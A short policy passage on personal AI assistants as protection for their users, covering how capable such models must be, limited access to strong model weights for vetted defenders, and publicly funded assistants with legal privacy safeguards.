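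It is uncertain how capable a personal AI must be to protect its user. A fairly modest model can check a contract or flag a suspicious call. Defending against intrusions may require a much stronger one, since attackers may have strong models too. Forlini relays reports that GLM-5.2 was on a par with Claude Opus 4.8. If a model that strong could also help people make pathogens, its developer could keep the weights private and give vetted defenders access before they need it.

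Personal AI does not protect people who cannot afford it. American states have had to provide lawyers for poor defendants in serious criminal cases since 1963, because the right to a lawyer means little to someone who cannot pay for one. A government could similarly fund a basic assistant that screens calls and checks contracts, but the law would have to stop officials from reading what people tell it.
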